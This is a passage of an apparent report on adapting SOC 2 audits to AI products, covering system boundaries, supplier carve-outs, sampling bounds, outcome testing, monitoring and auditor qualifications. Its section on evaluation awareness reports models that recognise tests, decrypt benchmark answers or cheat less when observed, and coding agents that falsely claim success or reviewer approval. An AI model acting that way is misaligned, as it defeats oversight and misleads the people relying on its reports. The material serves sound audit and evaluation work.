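| DC 1 | Services | An agent that answers shoppers and pays refunds |
| DC 2 | Commitments and system requirements | The agent never exceeds a shop's refund limit |
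| DC 3 | Infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data | Servers, prompts, support staff, chat records |
| DC 4 | Significant incidents | A fault in March that paid 212 refunds twice |
| DC 5 | Applicable criteria and the controls that meet them | The software blocks refunds above the limit |
| DC 6 | Controls that customers must operate | Each shop sets its own limit |
| DC 7 | Subservice organisations | The model supplier and the cloud host |
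| DC 8 | Irrelevant criteria, with reasons | A privacy criterion on collecting data, which the shops do |
| DC 9 | Significant changes during a Type 2 period | A new model in June |

The vendor could cover the model in one line under DC 3. METR, for example, lists OpenAI among its software as an "AI tool". That may well be enough for a report on a platform's security, but a shop would learn almost nothing from it about an agent that spends the shop's money.

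The AICPA last revised this material in 2022, when it changed its guidance on applying the Trust Services Criteria but not the criteria themselves. EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned that companies might still have to change their disclosures. On 17 November 2026 the AICPA asked for comments on an update to the criteria, according to its press release carried by Targeted News Service. KPMG includes management's description among the AI issues companies should consider for their SOC reports.

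New description criteria could help the shop more than the optional AI points of focus in the AICPA's October draft. If a vendor leaves out something important that the criteria require, the auditor has grounds to qualify the opinion. For an AI product, the most useful criteria would require the vendor to name the model and its versions, list what the product can do without human approval, and state its intended uses.

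### Drawing the boundary

METR draws its boundary around whatever directly supports its service, including the production platform and its software for passing requests to AI models. It excludes developers' test environments, which is reasonable as long as no sensitive data gets into them.

For the customer-service agent, the boundary might run as follows:

- Data: shoppers' messages and orders are inside from the moment the vendor receives them. So are the copies in prompts and logs, and any conversations the vendor keeps to improve the agent.
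- Prompts: the vendor's standing instructions are inside, and the vendor should control changes to them as strictly as changes to code. Adding "be generous with loyal customers" could alter thousands of refunds.
- Model: the supplier runs it, so the vendor can't describe the controls behind it. The vendor can still describe which version it uses, what data it sends and how it checks the replies.
- Tools: the order lookup and the refund function are inside. The payment company is outside, but the permission that lets the agent use it is inside.
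- Human review: the shop's employee is outside, while the rule that sends large refunds to that employee is inside.

A vendor could make its audit easier by describing only the servers and databases and treating the prompts as content. It could then get a clean opinion on ordinary security even though nobody had examined the part of the product that determines who gets a refund. An auditor should object, because paying refunds is part of the service. A buyer can roughly check for this omission by searching the description for the word "prompt".

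### Leaving the model supplier out or including it

The model supplier is a subservice organisation if the vendor needs the supplier's own controls to keep its commitments. The supplier almost certainly qualifies here, because the vendor promises confidentiality and shoppers' messages pass through the supplier's computers. Financial auditors have dealt with the same problem for years. The PCAOB's *AI 18* (here "AI" stands for "auditing interpretation") gives the example of a bank's trust department that relies on a data-processing firm. An auditor of the department's customers may need to consider controls at both the department and the firm.

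Under the carve-out method, the description names the supplier and the kinds of controls the vendor assumes the supplier has, but the auditor doesn't test those controls. METR uses this method for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosts its platform. METR assumes that AWS has two controls, one for the physical security of the data centres and one for the destruction of old equipment. METR's auditor found METR's controls suitably designed on the condition that AWS applied those two, and stated that it had not evaluated AWS's controls. METR remains responsible for monitoring its supplier, and reviews AWS's SOC 2 report every year.

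The customer-service vendor might assume that the model supplier deletes messages after 30 days and restricts which employees can read them. The shop would then need the supplier's SOC 2 report to learn whether an auditor had tested either practice. If that report excludes ("carves out") the supplier's own cloud host, the shop needs a third report, covering the host. The reports may also end on different dates. If the supplier's ends in June and the vendor's in December, the supplier can issue a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since June, but no auditor has checked that statement.

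Vendors also use contracts to fill the gap. The AI company Nomic lists "zero data retention" agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI next to its SOC 2 report. These agreements are useful because a supplier can't later leak data it hasn't kept. Nomic calls them attestations, but an agreement alone is not an attestation in the accounting sense.

Under the inclusive method, the vendor's description includes the supplier's relevant controls, and the vendor's auditor tests them. The supplier's management must sign its own assertion and give the auditor access to staff and records. The shop gets one report and one opinion on the whole chain, which is clearly better for it. But a large model supplier has thousands of business customers and little reason to admit an auditor from each. The inclusive method is realistic mainly when the supplier is small or belongs to the same corporate group as the vendor,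 so most buyers of AI products will get a carve-out report.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say is in scope

With a carve-out, much depends on the supplier's own report. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which of eight enterprise products are in scope for three audit programmes, including SOC 2 Type 2. Six are in scope for all three, including ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform, through which a vendor would normally reach the models. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for running voice and chat agents, are each in scope for only two, so a buyer of either should confirm that SOC 2 is one of them. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 and covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy.

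Anthropic lists Type 1 and Type 2 reports on a support page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API. The page doesn't give the period or categories they cover, so a customer has to request the report to find out. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*, a document about a Texas state certification, describes Claude for Enterprise as running in an environment covered by a Type 2 examination.

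OpenAI and Anthropic both define the scope by product, not by model. OpenAI's list includes no consumer plans, and Anthropic sends consumer users to a separate page. The model's name is therefore not enough to tell whether a SOC 2 report covers a given use, because people can reach the same model through a business product or a personal account.

OpenAI's public page is more specific, but a shop would learn little from either page about whether refunds will be correct. OpenAI doesn't list processing integrity, the most relevant category, among those its report covers. If the customer-service vendor carves out a supplier with a report like this, neither audit has to cover how well the model applies a refund policy. The vendor can partly make up for this by including processing integrity in its own report and checking the model's replies itself.

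### Controls that customers must operate

Some of the vendor's controls work only if the shop has certain controls of its own, which the description has to list as "complementary user entity controls". The shop might have to set a sensible refund limit, keep its refund policy up to date, remove former employees from the vendor's dashboard and deal promptly with the requests the agent passes on. The auditor tests none of this and assumes in the opinion that the shop does it all. METR needs no such controls, probably because it alone operates its platform.

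A vendor can abuse this arrangement by assigning difficult controls to its customers. Suppose the description makes each shop responsible for checking the accuracy of the agent's answers. The vendor could then get a clean opinion without any control over accuracy, while the shops check almost nothing because they bought the agent so that their staff wouldn't have to read every conversation. An auditor should ask whether customers can realistically operate each control assigned to them. Most shops could plausibly review a weekly sample of 50 conversations, but not verify every output.

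The AICPA distinguishes complementary controls from user responsibilities. The contents list of its SOC 2 guide, which the bookseller World of Books reproduces, has a heading for disclosures about both. The vendor can't meet its own criteria without a complementary control. A user responsibility is something the customer must do to benefit from the service, such as giving the agent the correct opening hours. Checking for wrong refunds belongs with the complementary controls, where the shop is more likely to notice it.

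### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose the vendor's audit covers January to December, and on 1 June the supplier replaces the model with a newer one under the same name. The vendor's code is unchanged, but the agent now interprets refund policies differently. DC 9 requires the vendor to disclose significant changes, but the vendor can only disclose changes it knows about.

The effect on the audit depends on how each control is implemented. The $100 limit is in the vendor's code, so it works the same way whichever model sends the request. A rule against refunding opened software might exist only as a sentence in the prompt, in which case it works only as well as the model follows it. Evidence from March does little to show whether the new model followed that sentence in September. The description should therefore identify the controls that depend on the model's behaviour, and the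 auditor would need evidence on them from both halves of the year.

A vendor can reduce the problem by asking the supplier for a fixed version of the model, testing the next version before switching, and recording the version used in every conversation. The fixed version is temporary, because suppliers eventually retire old versions. The supplier can also still make changes around the model, such as adding a filter on its replies, so the vendor should ask for a contract that requires notice of those changes too. The description could then list every version used during the year with its dates, so that a shop that had trouble in July would know which model to ask about.

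Even an accurate description can be out of date by the time a buyer reads it. METR described its platform as of 1 August 2025, but its auditor signed the report on 16 December. By then METR had changed the main internal service it used for evaluations, and it disclosed the change in a section on later events. A buyer of an AI product should look for such a section first.

### One agent in several uses

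The vendor may sell the same agent, with the same software, model and SOC 2 report, to a furniture shop and an online pharmacy. If the agent misreads a question at the furniture shop, a customer gets the wrong lampshade. If it wrongly tells a pharmacy customer that two medicines are safe together, that customer could end up in hospital.

SOC 2 reports acknowledge this limit in general terms. METR's auditor, for example, noted that the description serves the common needs of many readers and may omit things that matter to one of them. For an AI system, the description can omit the main risk. The vendor could address this by listing the uses it has assessed and those it excludes, and by enforcing the list with a control, such as blocking medical questions from customers it has not approved to ask them. The pharmacy would then see that its use was outside the audit, or that the vendor had taken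 specific precautions for it.

### AI tools that staff use without approval

An employee of the vendor might paste a shopper's angry message into a personal chatbot account to get help with a reply. The message would then have left the system that management described, though management may sincerely believe the description is complete. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Expands Claude Compliance API With 28 Enterprise Security Integrations* (2026) describes how employees discuss sensitive business and upload files in AI assistants where security teams can't easily see them. The integrations connect Claude to monitoring products those teams already use. They should help with Claude accounts the company manages, but not with an employee who uses a different assistant on a personal phone.

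An auditor cannot give an opinion on an AI tool that staff use without the vendor's knowledge. But the vendor can describe its controls against such use, and the auditor can test them. These controls might include an approved assistant for drafting replies, a block on other AI sites from work computers, and limits on who can copy shoppers' messages. The approved assistant may be the most effective, since staff who already have a good tool have less reason to find their own.

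### Actions that no named person ordered

SOC 2 access controls mostly assume that an account belongs to a person or to a program that does the same thing each time, and an AI agent does not fit either description well. If a shop manager asks who issued a $95 refund for a lamp that was never broken, the payment record may show only the vendor's general account for the agent.

Records are more misleading when an agent works through an employee's account, because its actions look like the employee's. In *AIエージェントでSOC 2のアクセス管理に盲点 人間のIDを借りるエージェントをどう監査するか*, a Japanese article on auditing agents that borrow human IDs, 三村 (2026) calls this a blind spot in SOC 2's access controls and identifies a similar one in change management. The second could arise at any company. METR, for example, requires each change to its software to be approved by someone other than the person who made it. If one engineer's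 agent wrote a change and another engineer's agent approved it, both through their owners' accounts, the log would show two people even though neither had read the code.

The vendor can make the agent's actions traceable by giving it its own account, with only the permissions it needs and a named employee who answers for it. For each refund, the log should record the shopper's message, the versions of the prompt and model, the tool the agent used and the rule that allowed the payment. Nobody ordered the $95 refund, but an auditor could see from the log that the shop's manager had set the limit at $100 and that a named person at the vendor had released the prompt. The auditor could then examine both decisions. Tracing a refund to these decisions seems a workable substitute for a human order, if the system description states which actions the agent may take under a standing rule.

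### Organisation, system or use

These difficulties raise the question of what the audit should cover. SOC 2 generally examines a system, while the AICPA's cybersecurity examination usually covers a whole organisation, although management can narrow it to one system or business unit. According to the *Comparison of SOC 1®, SOC 2®, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, management is responsible for every control in its cybersecurity programme, including those that a third party performs, and the description has to address them all. Management therefore can't carve out a supplier's controls from the cybersecurity examination, although it can in SOC 2.

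In the NIST framework, Govern covers the organisation, Measure and Manage mostly cover a system, and MAP 1.1 covers a particular use. The framework also covers suppliers, since under MANAGE 3.2 a company monitors the pre-trained models it builds on. A vendor could carve out its model supplier's controls from a NIST-based report, but not its own duty to monitor the model.

If the audit covered only the organisation, the pharmacy would learn that the vendor has a sensible AI policy, but nothing about how the system handles medical questions. Auditing every use separately would give the pharmacy that information, but it could bring back the separate audit for each customer that SOC 2 is meant to avoid. The system is probably the best main unit to audit, with the organisation's policies examined once and each group of similar uses listed with its own risks and limits. SOC 2 already combines levels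 this way, since a report on one system includes criteria about the company's board and code of conduct. The vendor would need perhaps three or four groups, such as ordinary retail, financial services and health, and a pharmacy could see at once whether the auditor had examined uses like its own.

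## Testing controls and testing the model

An auditor can test whether a vendor follows its own rules (a control test) and whether the vendor's AI behaves acceptably (an outcome test). For a hiring tool, a control test might show that staff ran a bias test before each release. An outcome test might show how often the tool advances women compared with men. SOC 2 auditors mostly do control tests, and their methods carry over to AI quite well. Outcome tests are harder because they can require thousands of trials, their results go out of date with each new version, and some models can now distinguish a test from real use.

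### Testing the release control

A hypothetical vendor sells software that ranks job applicants. It tunes its model separately for each employer, so it released 400 versions last year. Before each release, an analyst runs the bias test from the rewritten MEASURE 2.11, and the head of product stops any version that falls below the 80% threshold.

An auditor has four ways to test this control:

- Inquiry: the auditor asks the analyst and the head of product how the test works and what they do after a bad result. People often describe a procedure as it should be, so inquiry alone isn't enough.
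- Observation: the auditor watches the analyst test a version. This shows that the analyst knows how, but it covers one release, and people take more care when an auditor is in the room.
- Inspection: the auditor picks a sample of releases and reads the test record and sign-off for each, checking that both came before the release.
- Reperformance: the auditor runs the test again on the same version with the same data. This would catch an analyst who recorded 84% when the true figure was 74%.

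Reperformance is the best evidence of the four, but it works only if the vendor has kept the old version and the test data. It also confirms only that the vendor calculated its chosen metric correctly, not that the metric is a good one.

The vendor could instead have software block any release that lacks a test record. Because ordinary software does the same thing every time, an auditor can test the block a few times and then check that nobody changed or bypassed it during the year. A few tests aren't enough for the model, because a sensible answer about one applicant is weak evidence that its answer about the next will be sensible.

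### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the auditor inspects 25 of the 400 releases, chosen at random, and finds a proper test for each. Some of the other 375 may still have gone out untested. If the true share of untested releases is p, the chance that all n sampled releases are clean is (1 − p)^n. The auditor sets that chance equal to α, the risk of error they will accept, and solves for p:

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

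At 90% confidence, α is 0.1. With 25 clean items, the bound is 8.8%, so up to about 35 of the 400 releases could have gone out untested. If more than 8.8% of releases had lacked a test, a random sample of 25 would have included at least one of them at least nine times in ten. One untested release among the 25 would raise the bound to about 14.7%. With 60 clean items, the bound falls to 3.8%, or about 15 releases.

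These limits are loose, but auditors can reasonably accept them because they have also examined the control's design and talked to the people who operate it, and because a missed test doesn't always lead to a biased release. If a vendor has only ten releases a year, the auditor can check every one instead of sampling.

### The same formula applied to the model

The hiring tool also writes a short summary of each applicant for the recruiter, and the vendor has promised that no summary will mention pregnancy, illness or disability. The auditor runs 25 applications through the tool and finds no mention of them. By the same formula, up to 8.8% of summaries could still mention one of them, which would affect up to 8,800 people a year at an employer with 100,000 annual applicants.

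A buyer might accept a rate of 1 in 10,000, which would be ten people. To rule out a higher rate, the auditor needs about 23,000 trials with no bad summaries at 90% confidence, or about 30,000 at 95%. If one bad summary turns up, the auditor needs about 39,000 trials in total, with no others, to support the same claim at 90%.

Generating 23,000 summaries costs little, but judging them at 30 seconds each would take a person about 190 hours. The auditor could use another model as the judge, but that model would also make errors. If it missed one bad summary in five, the bound would weaken from 1 in 10,000 to 1.25 in 10,000. The auditor would have to measure the judge's miss rate to calculate this change.

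The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. Rewording each of 230 applications a hundred times would produce 23,000 trials, but far fewer than 23,000 independent pieces of evidence. And the bound holds only for the kinds of applications sampled and the version tested. Giving each of the vendor's 400 versions its own bound of 1 in 10,000 would take about 9.2 million trials, so in practice an auditor would have to group similar versions and argue that they behave alike.

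### When the controls and the model disagree

A model can fail even when every control passes. Suppose the analyst tests each version on past applications for office jobs, and a warehouse chain then starts using the tool. The model marks down anyone with an employment gap, which removes many women who took time off to raise children. The office data contained few such gaps, so every test came out well. The auditor finds all 25 records complete and gives a clean opinion, even though the chain is turning away good applicants.

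A control can also fail when the model is fair. The analyst might skip the test for nine of the 25 sampled releases, and those nine might all treat men and women almost equally. The auditor would probably qualify the opinion, and rightly, since nobody at the vendor knew that those versions were fair and the next one might not be. But an employer that rejected the tool because of the qualified opinion would have rejected a fair tool.

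Baker Tilly recommends controls that would narrow this gap. Under SOC 2's processing integrity category, the firm suggests testing models for accuracy, bias and error rates before deployment, recording every retraining, and monitoring deployed models for errors and drift. A vendor that did all this would be more likely to notice the problem at the warehouse chain. But these are still controls, and Baker Tilly doesn't specify an error rate or fairness ratio that the model has to meet.

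### Weak metrics

Even 100 applicants per group, the minimum in the rewritten MEASURE 2.11, is too few for a reliable result. If a fair tool advances 30% of both men and women, and an analyst tests it on 100 of each, one group's share would fall below 80% of the other's in roughly three tests out of ten by chance alone. With 1,000 of each, that would happen in about one test in a thousand. A vendor with small samples would therefore stop many good releases, and might rerun failed tests with fresh applicants until they passed. An auditor who saw only the final records would miss this, so it is worth asking for the records of every run.

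A large sample doesn't help if the metric measures the wrong thing. The ratio would be 100% if the tool advanced men and women at the same rate, even if the tool put the women at the bottom of the list, where a busy recruiter never looks.

Safety benchmarks have similar problems. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers. The scores in those cases showed something about the model's ingenuity but little about its research skills. An auditor who reran the benchmark might well have got the same high score and confirmed the result.

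### Drift

Drift is a gradual change in how well a model performs, and it can happen even if nobody changes the model. A version of the hiring tool might pass its test in January. By June, many applicants are using AI to polish their CVs, and the phrases that used to distinguish strong candidates have become common. The unchanged model's rankings are now worse, perhaps more so for some groups than for others.

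This makes it hard to give an opinion on a model's behaviour over a period, as a Type 2 report does for controls. In December, the record of a January bias test is still good evidence that someone ran the test, but poor evidence of how the tool treated applicants in June. An auditor could run applications from each quarter through the version in use at the time, if the vendor had archived it. Nobody can repeat the test if the tool relies on another company's model and that company has retired it.

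### Models that recognise a test

An outcome test is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it does in real use. Language models are now fairly good at telling the two apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The weakest model scored 0.76 and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. A score of 0.89 means that, given one random record from a test and one from real use, the model would rate the test record as more test-like about 89% of the time. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

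Li and colleagues chose the questions that worked best for each model, so their scores are closer to an upper limit than to a model's unprompted performance. Other evidence suggests that the ability to recognize tests is widespread. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of any of the six models studied. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

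A model's recognising a test matters to an auditor only if it changes what the model does, and the findings on this conflict. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Sheshadri and colleagues found a difference in compliance above 1% in only five of 25 models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added or removed a model's written thoughts about being in a test. This changed how often models took covert actions in one experiment, but had little or no effect in another on open-weight models.

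Some of the newest models seem more sensitive to cues that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous forum researcher peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice called it very tentative.

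Anthropic found that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because an auditor can't adjust a test result for a bias of unknown size and direction.

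Tests can also understate a model's safety. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. A model that guesses the wrong purpose may therefore look less safe than it is.

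*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. An accountant in that position would disclaim an opinion. An auditor of a hiring tool would seldom need to go that far, because a simple ranking model cannot recognise a test. If the tool uses a language model, though, it could easily recognise a batch of 2,000 CVs that differ only in the names as a discrimination test. Real applications with small edits, sent through the live system a few at a time, would be much harder to recognise as a test.

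Developers are trying a similar approach. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI's researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model continue them. This helps, but the conversations still contain traces of the earlier model. Li and colleagues found that conversations written by Claude looked more like real use to every judge, even after they replaced up to nine of the last messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family as the one being tested.

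An auditor can also look at what the AI has already done. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. In about 2% of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by announcing that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. In some sessions, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. So when an auditor tests controls and finds that an agent wrote "approved by reviewer" in a release record, the auditor needs to see the reviewer's own log.

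### A prototype that grades process and outcome

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes an assessment that covers both the controls and the model. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed it for outside experts. NIST and PwC, one of the largest accounting firms, sponsored the work.

The assessor first identifies the people who lead, design, build, deploy and use the system, and people it affects. The assessor interviews them about each stage of the system's life, from the original idea to monitoring, and collects the data, code, models and documents. The next step is to fill in a "maturity matrix" with separate process and outcome rows for each subject and four levels from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". For example, one process row covers whether the team studied how staff do the job today, and the matching outcome row covers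 whether the finished system fits into that work. Finally, the assessor gives the whole system one of four grades, the lowest meaning that the assessor didn't get enough access to judge.

Separate rows are a good idea, because the quality of a system doesn't always match the care its team took. But not all the outcome rows measure the system's behaviour. For fit, the difference between two levels is whether the system aligns with "some" or "most" existing best practices, and two assessors could easily disagree about that.

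Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two real systems. One was a tool that tagged business documents at a large private company, which had already abandoned it. They interviewed four employees there. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people while the tool was still in testing. They also showed the prototype to six experts in AI auditing and governance in interviews of 60 to 90 minutes.

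The interviews found problems that a test of the model would have missed. The company had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. A designer in one of the pilots described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a staff member who used the tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out. Turnover had also left gaps in what people could remember, and the housing tool was on its third development team.

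The outcome half remains almost untested. The researchers did not collect the data used, the model's recorded performance or the documentation in either pilot. They acknowledged this and noted that outsiders often can't get such material unless the law requires it. The trial therefore shows that interviews can reveal weaknesses in how an organisation builds AI, a useful but unsurprising result. It provides no evidence that an assessor could use the matrix to tell whether a housing tool is fair.

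The experts mostly liked the design, but three thought errors could arise, partly because assessors might judge the same facts differently. One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to such an assessment. Judging by SOC 2, pressure from customers could change this.

### Continuous monitoring

Continuous testing is the obvious remedy if a yearly test goes out of date. In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) propose a method for this, modelled on how security teams monitor their systems. They first rated 13 frameworks from 0 to 5 on governance, operations and audit. The NIST framework scored 0 for audit because it has no method for turning measurements into an audit conclusion. Lupo and colleagues wrote the rating scale themselves and acknowledged that it could favour their proposal, but the NIST framework clearly lacks such a method.

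Under this method, a company's leaders make a claim about an AI system, and staff break it down into objectives, risks and tests. Each test draws on logs or security tools and produces a stream of passes and failures. Software calculates the success rate of each test, combines the rates using weights the company chose, and compares the result with a threshold at each level. The company can repeat the calculation daily or after every change.

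Lupo and colleagues describe a fictitious firm with 2,000 staff that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and an agent called PolicyHelper. The firm's board claims that both tools protect data and resist manipulation, and seven tests support the claim. The shares below combine the weights the firm gave to each test and to each of the two risks.

| What the test covers | Share of total | Score |
|---|---|---|
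| Labels on sensitive files | 21% | 78% |
| Rules that stop Copilot summarising sensitive files | 21% | 85% |
| Logging of interactions | 12% | 95% |
| Blocks on unapproved AI tools | 6% | 90% |
| Simulated attacks on the agent | 20% | 70% |
| Live protection against abusive prompts | 12% | 80% |
| Login rules | 8% | 90% |

The simulated attacks succeeded in three of ten attempts. The last three tests make up the branch on manipulation, which scored 77% and missed its 80% threshold. But the total was 81.8%, just above the board's 80% threshold, so the firm received the status "Green with Exceptions". With these weights, the total would have reached 80% even if every attack had succeeded, provided the other six tests had scored 100%.

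Lupo and colleagues recognise that a total can hide a failure. Their remedy is to test each branch separately and record any failure as an exception that staff must fix. That works for a manager who reads the exceptions, but a customer who saw only "Green" would not know that the agent gave in to 30% of attacks, when the claim was that it resisted them. For a claim like this, it would be better to require every branch to pass.

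The example also shows that companies find settings and security controls easy to monitor, since six of the seven tests check that one of these is working. Only the simulated attacks test how the agent behaves, and the firm ran those before release, so the continuous monitoring covers the controls. The method also relies on evidence from the firm's tools. Lupo and colleagues state that it doesn't verify those tools, so a faulty log could produce a reassuring score every day.

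Monitoring would still help with the hiring tool. The vendor could calculate the shares of men and women advanced each week and discover in June that the warehouse chain had a problem, instead of waiting for the next audit. With only 100 men and 100 women a week, a fair tool would set off about 16 false alarms a year, so the vendor would need more applicants for reliable weekly tests. Logs record whom the tool rejected, but no one learns how those people would have done in the job, so the vendor couldn't tell whether the rejections were right. An auditor could check the monitoring by recalculating some of the weekly figures from the raw records and reviewing what staff did when the figures showed a problem.

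### Whether to audit the process alone

With outcome tests this difficult, accountants have good reasons to examine only the process. They already know how to check dated records of tests and approvals, and they wouldn't have to choose a fairness threshold for every customer. A sound process also remains useful after the vendor replaces the model. SOC 2 examines process too, and buyers find the report useful.

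This position is weak because it assumes that a good process leads to good behaviour. Kim and colleagues make the same assumption and acknowledge that their framework doesn't try to establish the link, which would take long studies across many fields. In computer security, experience provides a rough check, because a company with bad controls may suffer a breach and hear about it from customers. Hiring lacks a similar check, because rejected applicants usually never learn why they were rejected. A vendor could faithfully run a useless bias test for years and get a clean opinion every time, and neither the vendor nor the employer would have much reason to doubt the test.

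Testing only outcomes would be a mistake too. Kim and colleagues cite research by Birhane and colleagues, who say auditors poorly understand the organisations around models because of the heavy focus on the models' outputs. A good result for version 212 of a model gives little assurance if the vendor has no reliable way to check version 213.

Auditing only the process seems too weak for a tool that can harm people without the buyer noticing. In the same report, the auditor could give an opinion on the release control and list the results of rerunning the bias test on a sample of versions, with the date, the data and the number of applicants for each. An employer could see that the lowest ratio was 83% and decide whether that was good enough for its own hiring. The auditor would have to vouch for that number but not for the fairness of the tool.

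## Competence and independence of the auditors

An auditor who reruns a hiring tool's bias test needs to know enough about models and statistics to recognise a bad test, and must be willing to report a bad result to the vendor paying for the audit. A team of accountants and machine-learning specialists could probably supply the expertise, but independence is harder to secure. SOC 2 now has a problem with cheap and careless reports. A large experiment in India found that auditors reported truthfully far more often when the companies they audited no longer chose and paid them.

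### What the attestation standards demand

AT-C 105 does not list qualifications for each subject. The partner in charge must be satisfied that the team and any outside specialists together know the subject and are competent to do the work. An accountant who has never trained a model can therefore lead an examination of one, as long as others on the engagement have the knowledge.

Under AT-C 205, the accountant can rely on a specialist only after assessing whether that person is competent and objective. The accountant also has to understand the field well enough to agree on the task with the specialist and judge the result. The accountant remains solely responsible for the opinion, even if the specialist's test turns out to be worthless.

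Suppose a specialist reports that a hiring tool advances women at 83% of the rate for men, just above the vendor's 80% threshold. The partner should ask how many applicants the test covered, whether anyone discarded earlier runs, and whether the vendor used the same applications to train the model. A partner who doesn't know to ask these questions is passing on the specialist's work without evaluating it.

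SOC 2 auditors can already do the control tests in an AI engagement, but most of them have had no reason to learn how to design an experiment, estimate the rate of a rare failure or attack a language model. They would also need to understand the field in which the system is used. An audit of a hiring tool requires some knowledge of employment law, and an audit of a tool that summarises medical notes requires someone who would notice a dangerous omission.

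The Alan Turing Institute studied the skills AI auditors need for the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It found that every AI auditor needs to understand risks, regulation, ethics and the sector, and be able to judge a system's effects on society. Auditors of governance depend more on skills such as leadership and strategy, while those who test systems need deeper technical knowledge. Few people have all these skills, which is a good reason to use teams. Assurance firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and few have much practical use.

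### Routes to qualification

An accountant needs a licence from a US state to sign a SOC 2 opinion. Candidates study accounting, pass a national exam and work under supervision. Since 2024 they have been able to choose an exam section on information systems that covers SOC engagements, but they can get the licence without testing an AI model.

Accounting firms must also have their work reviewed by other accountants, normally every three years. The reviewer examines a sample of the firm's engagements. If the firm does SOC 2 examinations or certain government, pension or bank audits, the AICPA requires the sample to include some of each. An AI examination under a new name would not be among the required types, so a reviewer could pass a firm without looking at any of its AI examinations. The AICPA could add them to the required types, but it would then need reviewers who understood them.

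Bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 have had their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, since 2025. It builds on the general rules for certification bodies, and AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course* lists the AI-specific additions as competence, impartiality, process and audit time. The rule on time is useful because SOC 2 has no minimum number of hours. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to assess certification bodies, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), which provides an outside check on whether they follow the rules.

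BSI, the British standards body, gives two reasons for ISO/IEC 42006: a shortage of qualified auditors, and doubts about the independence of the many AI developers that also sell assurance. BSI sells certification itself, so it benefits when customers doubt its unaccredited competitors, but both problems are real. In ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*, Esther Mallowah, the English accounting institute's head of technology policy, calls the standard "a helpful tool" but notes that no comprehensive framework for AI assurance exists. The standard covers only audits of management systems, so a certification body could meet every requirement without employing anyone who could rerun the bias test.

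AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents, accredits auditors itself. An audit firm starts with provisional accreditation and gets full status after a "witness audit", in which an observer follows the firm through a real engagement. This is probably a better test of skill than an exam. Sensiba, one of the firms in the scheme, lists the others as Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. It says the auditor has to review the agent's production code, configuration and logs. Few SOC 2 auditors examine a product that closely.

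Individuals can also get credentials. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 certification scheme* describes one for lead auditors of AI management systems, and ISACA, the association of IT auditors, offers an AI audit credential to people who already hold certain audit qualifications. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors has existed since late 2023, according to IAPP's *A new association wants to professionalize the AI auditing industry*. A credential shows that one person has studied the subject, but a buyer would still need to know whether that person worked on the audit and whether their employer would let them report unfavorable findings.

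| Route | Who checks | What they check | Main gap for an AI audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPA licence and peer review | State boards and other accountants | Education, exam, experience and a sample of the firm's work | No required skill in testing models |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Accreditation bodies | The certification body's competence, impartiality and audit time | Covers audits of management, not of models |
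| AIUC accreditation | AIUC | A real audit, with an observer | AIUC gains from more certificates |
| Individual credential | Training or professional body | One person's knowledge | No check on the employer |

Passing both a SOC 2 peer review and an AIUC witness audit would show more about an accounting firm than passing either alone. Several firms on Sensiba's list could do both.

### The UK government's roadmap

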